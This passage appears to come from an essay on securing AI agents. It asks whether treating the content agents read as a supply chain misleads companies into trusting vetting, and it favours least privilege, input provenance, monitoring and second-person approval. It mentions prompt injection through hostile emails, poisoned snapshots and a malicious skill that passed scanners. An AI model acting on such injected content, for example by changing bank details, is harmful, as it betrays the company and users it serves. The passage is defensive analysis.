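A serious objection to treating content as part of a supply chain is that the language of approved suppliers, certified components and clean scans may lead managers to think that enough vetting can make open content safe. A pinned package stays as it was when it was reviewed, but a mailbox that was harmless in the morning can receive a hostile message at noon. A company that believed in vetting might buy a scanner, collect vendor certificates, and then let its assistant change bank details without approval.

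Some of the evidence supports the objection. Scanners passed AIR's skill, poisoned snapshots pass hash checks, and the eight-nation guidance contains little that applies to a mailbox. Google has done much to extend software controls to AI, but even there, Chuvakin warns against applying software risk models to AI supply chains without changes, because data is harder to track than code and nobody can inspect a model the way they would inspect a program.

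Software supply chain security doesn't promise safety through vetting. Jia Tan passed two years of scrutiny before planting the XZ Utils backdoor. Its practices also include keeping an inventory, granting each component few permissions and preparing for recovery, which remain useful when vetting fails. Tan and colleagues include restricted permissions, network limits and central logging in their design because prevention is difficult. After reviewing six cases from the second quarter of 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project similarly recommended limiting what tools and credentials can do, tracking where inputs came from and monitoring what agents do.

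This reply is mostly right, but it overstates what the comparison contributes. Least privilege is a general principle of computer security, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* derives much the same advice from operating systems. The supply chain comparison adds two more specific practices: asking who can write to each source, including people the company has never dealt with, and keeping records that let the company find everything a bad source has affected. A company can easily overlook both if it sees prompt injection only as a defect in the model.

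It would take a study of actual companies to find out whether the comparison misleads people in practice. The risk seems greatest where somebody can mark a source as approved and then forget about it. If the furniture maker had one week to spend on security, it would gain more from requiring a second person to approve changes to bank details than from vetting web pages. The assistant will read different pages the following week, but the approval step works whether or not anyone has vetted the source.
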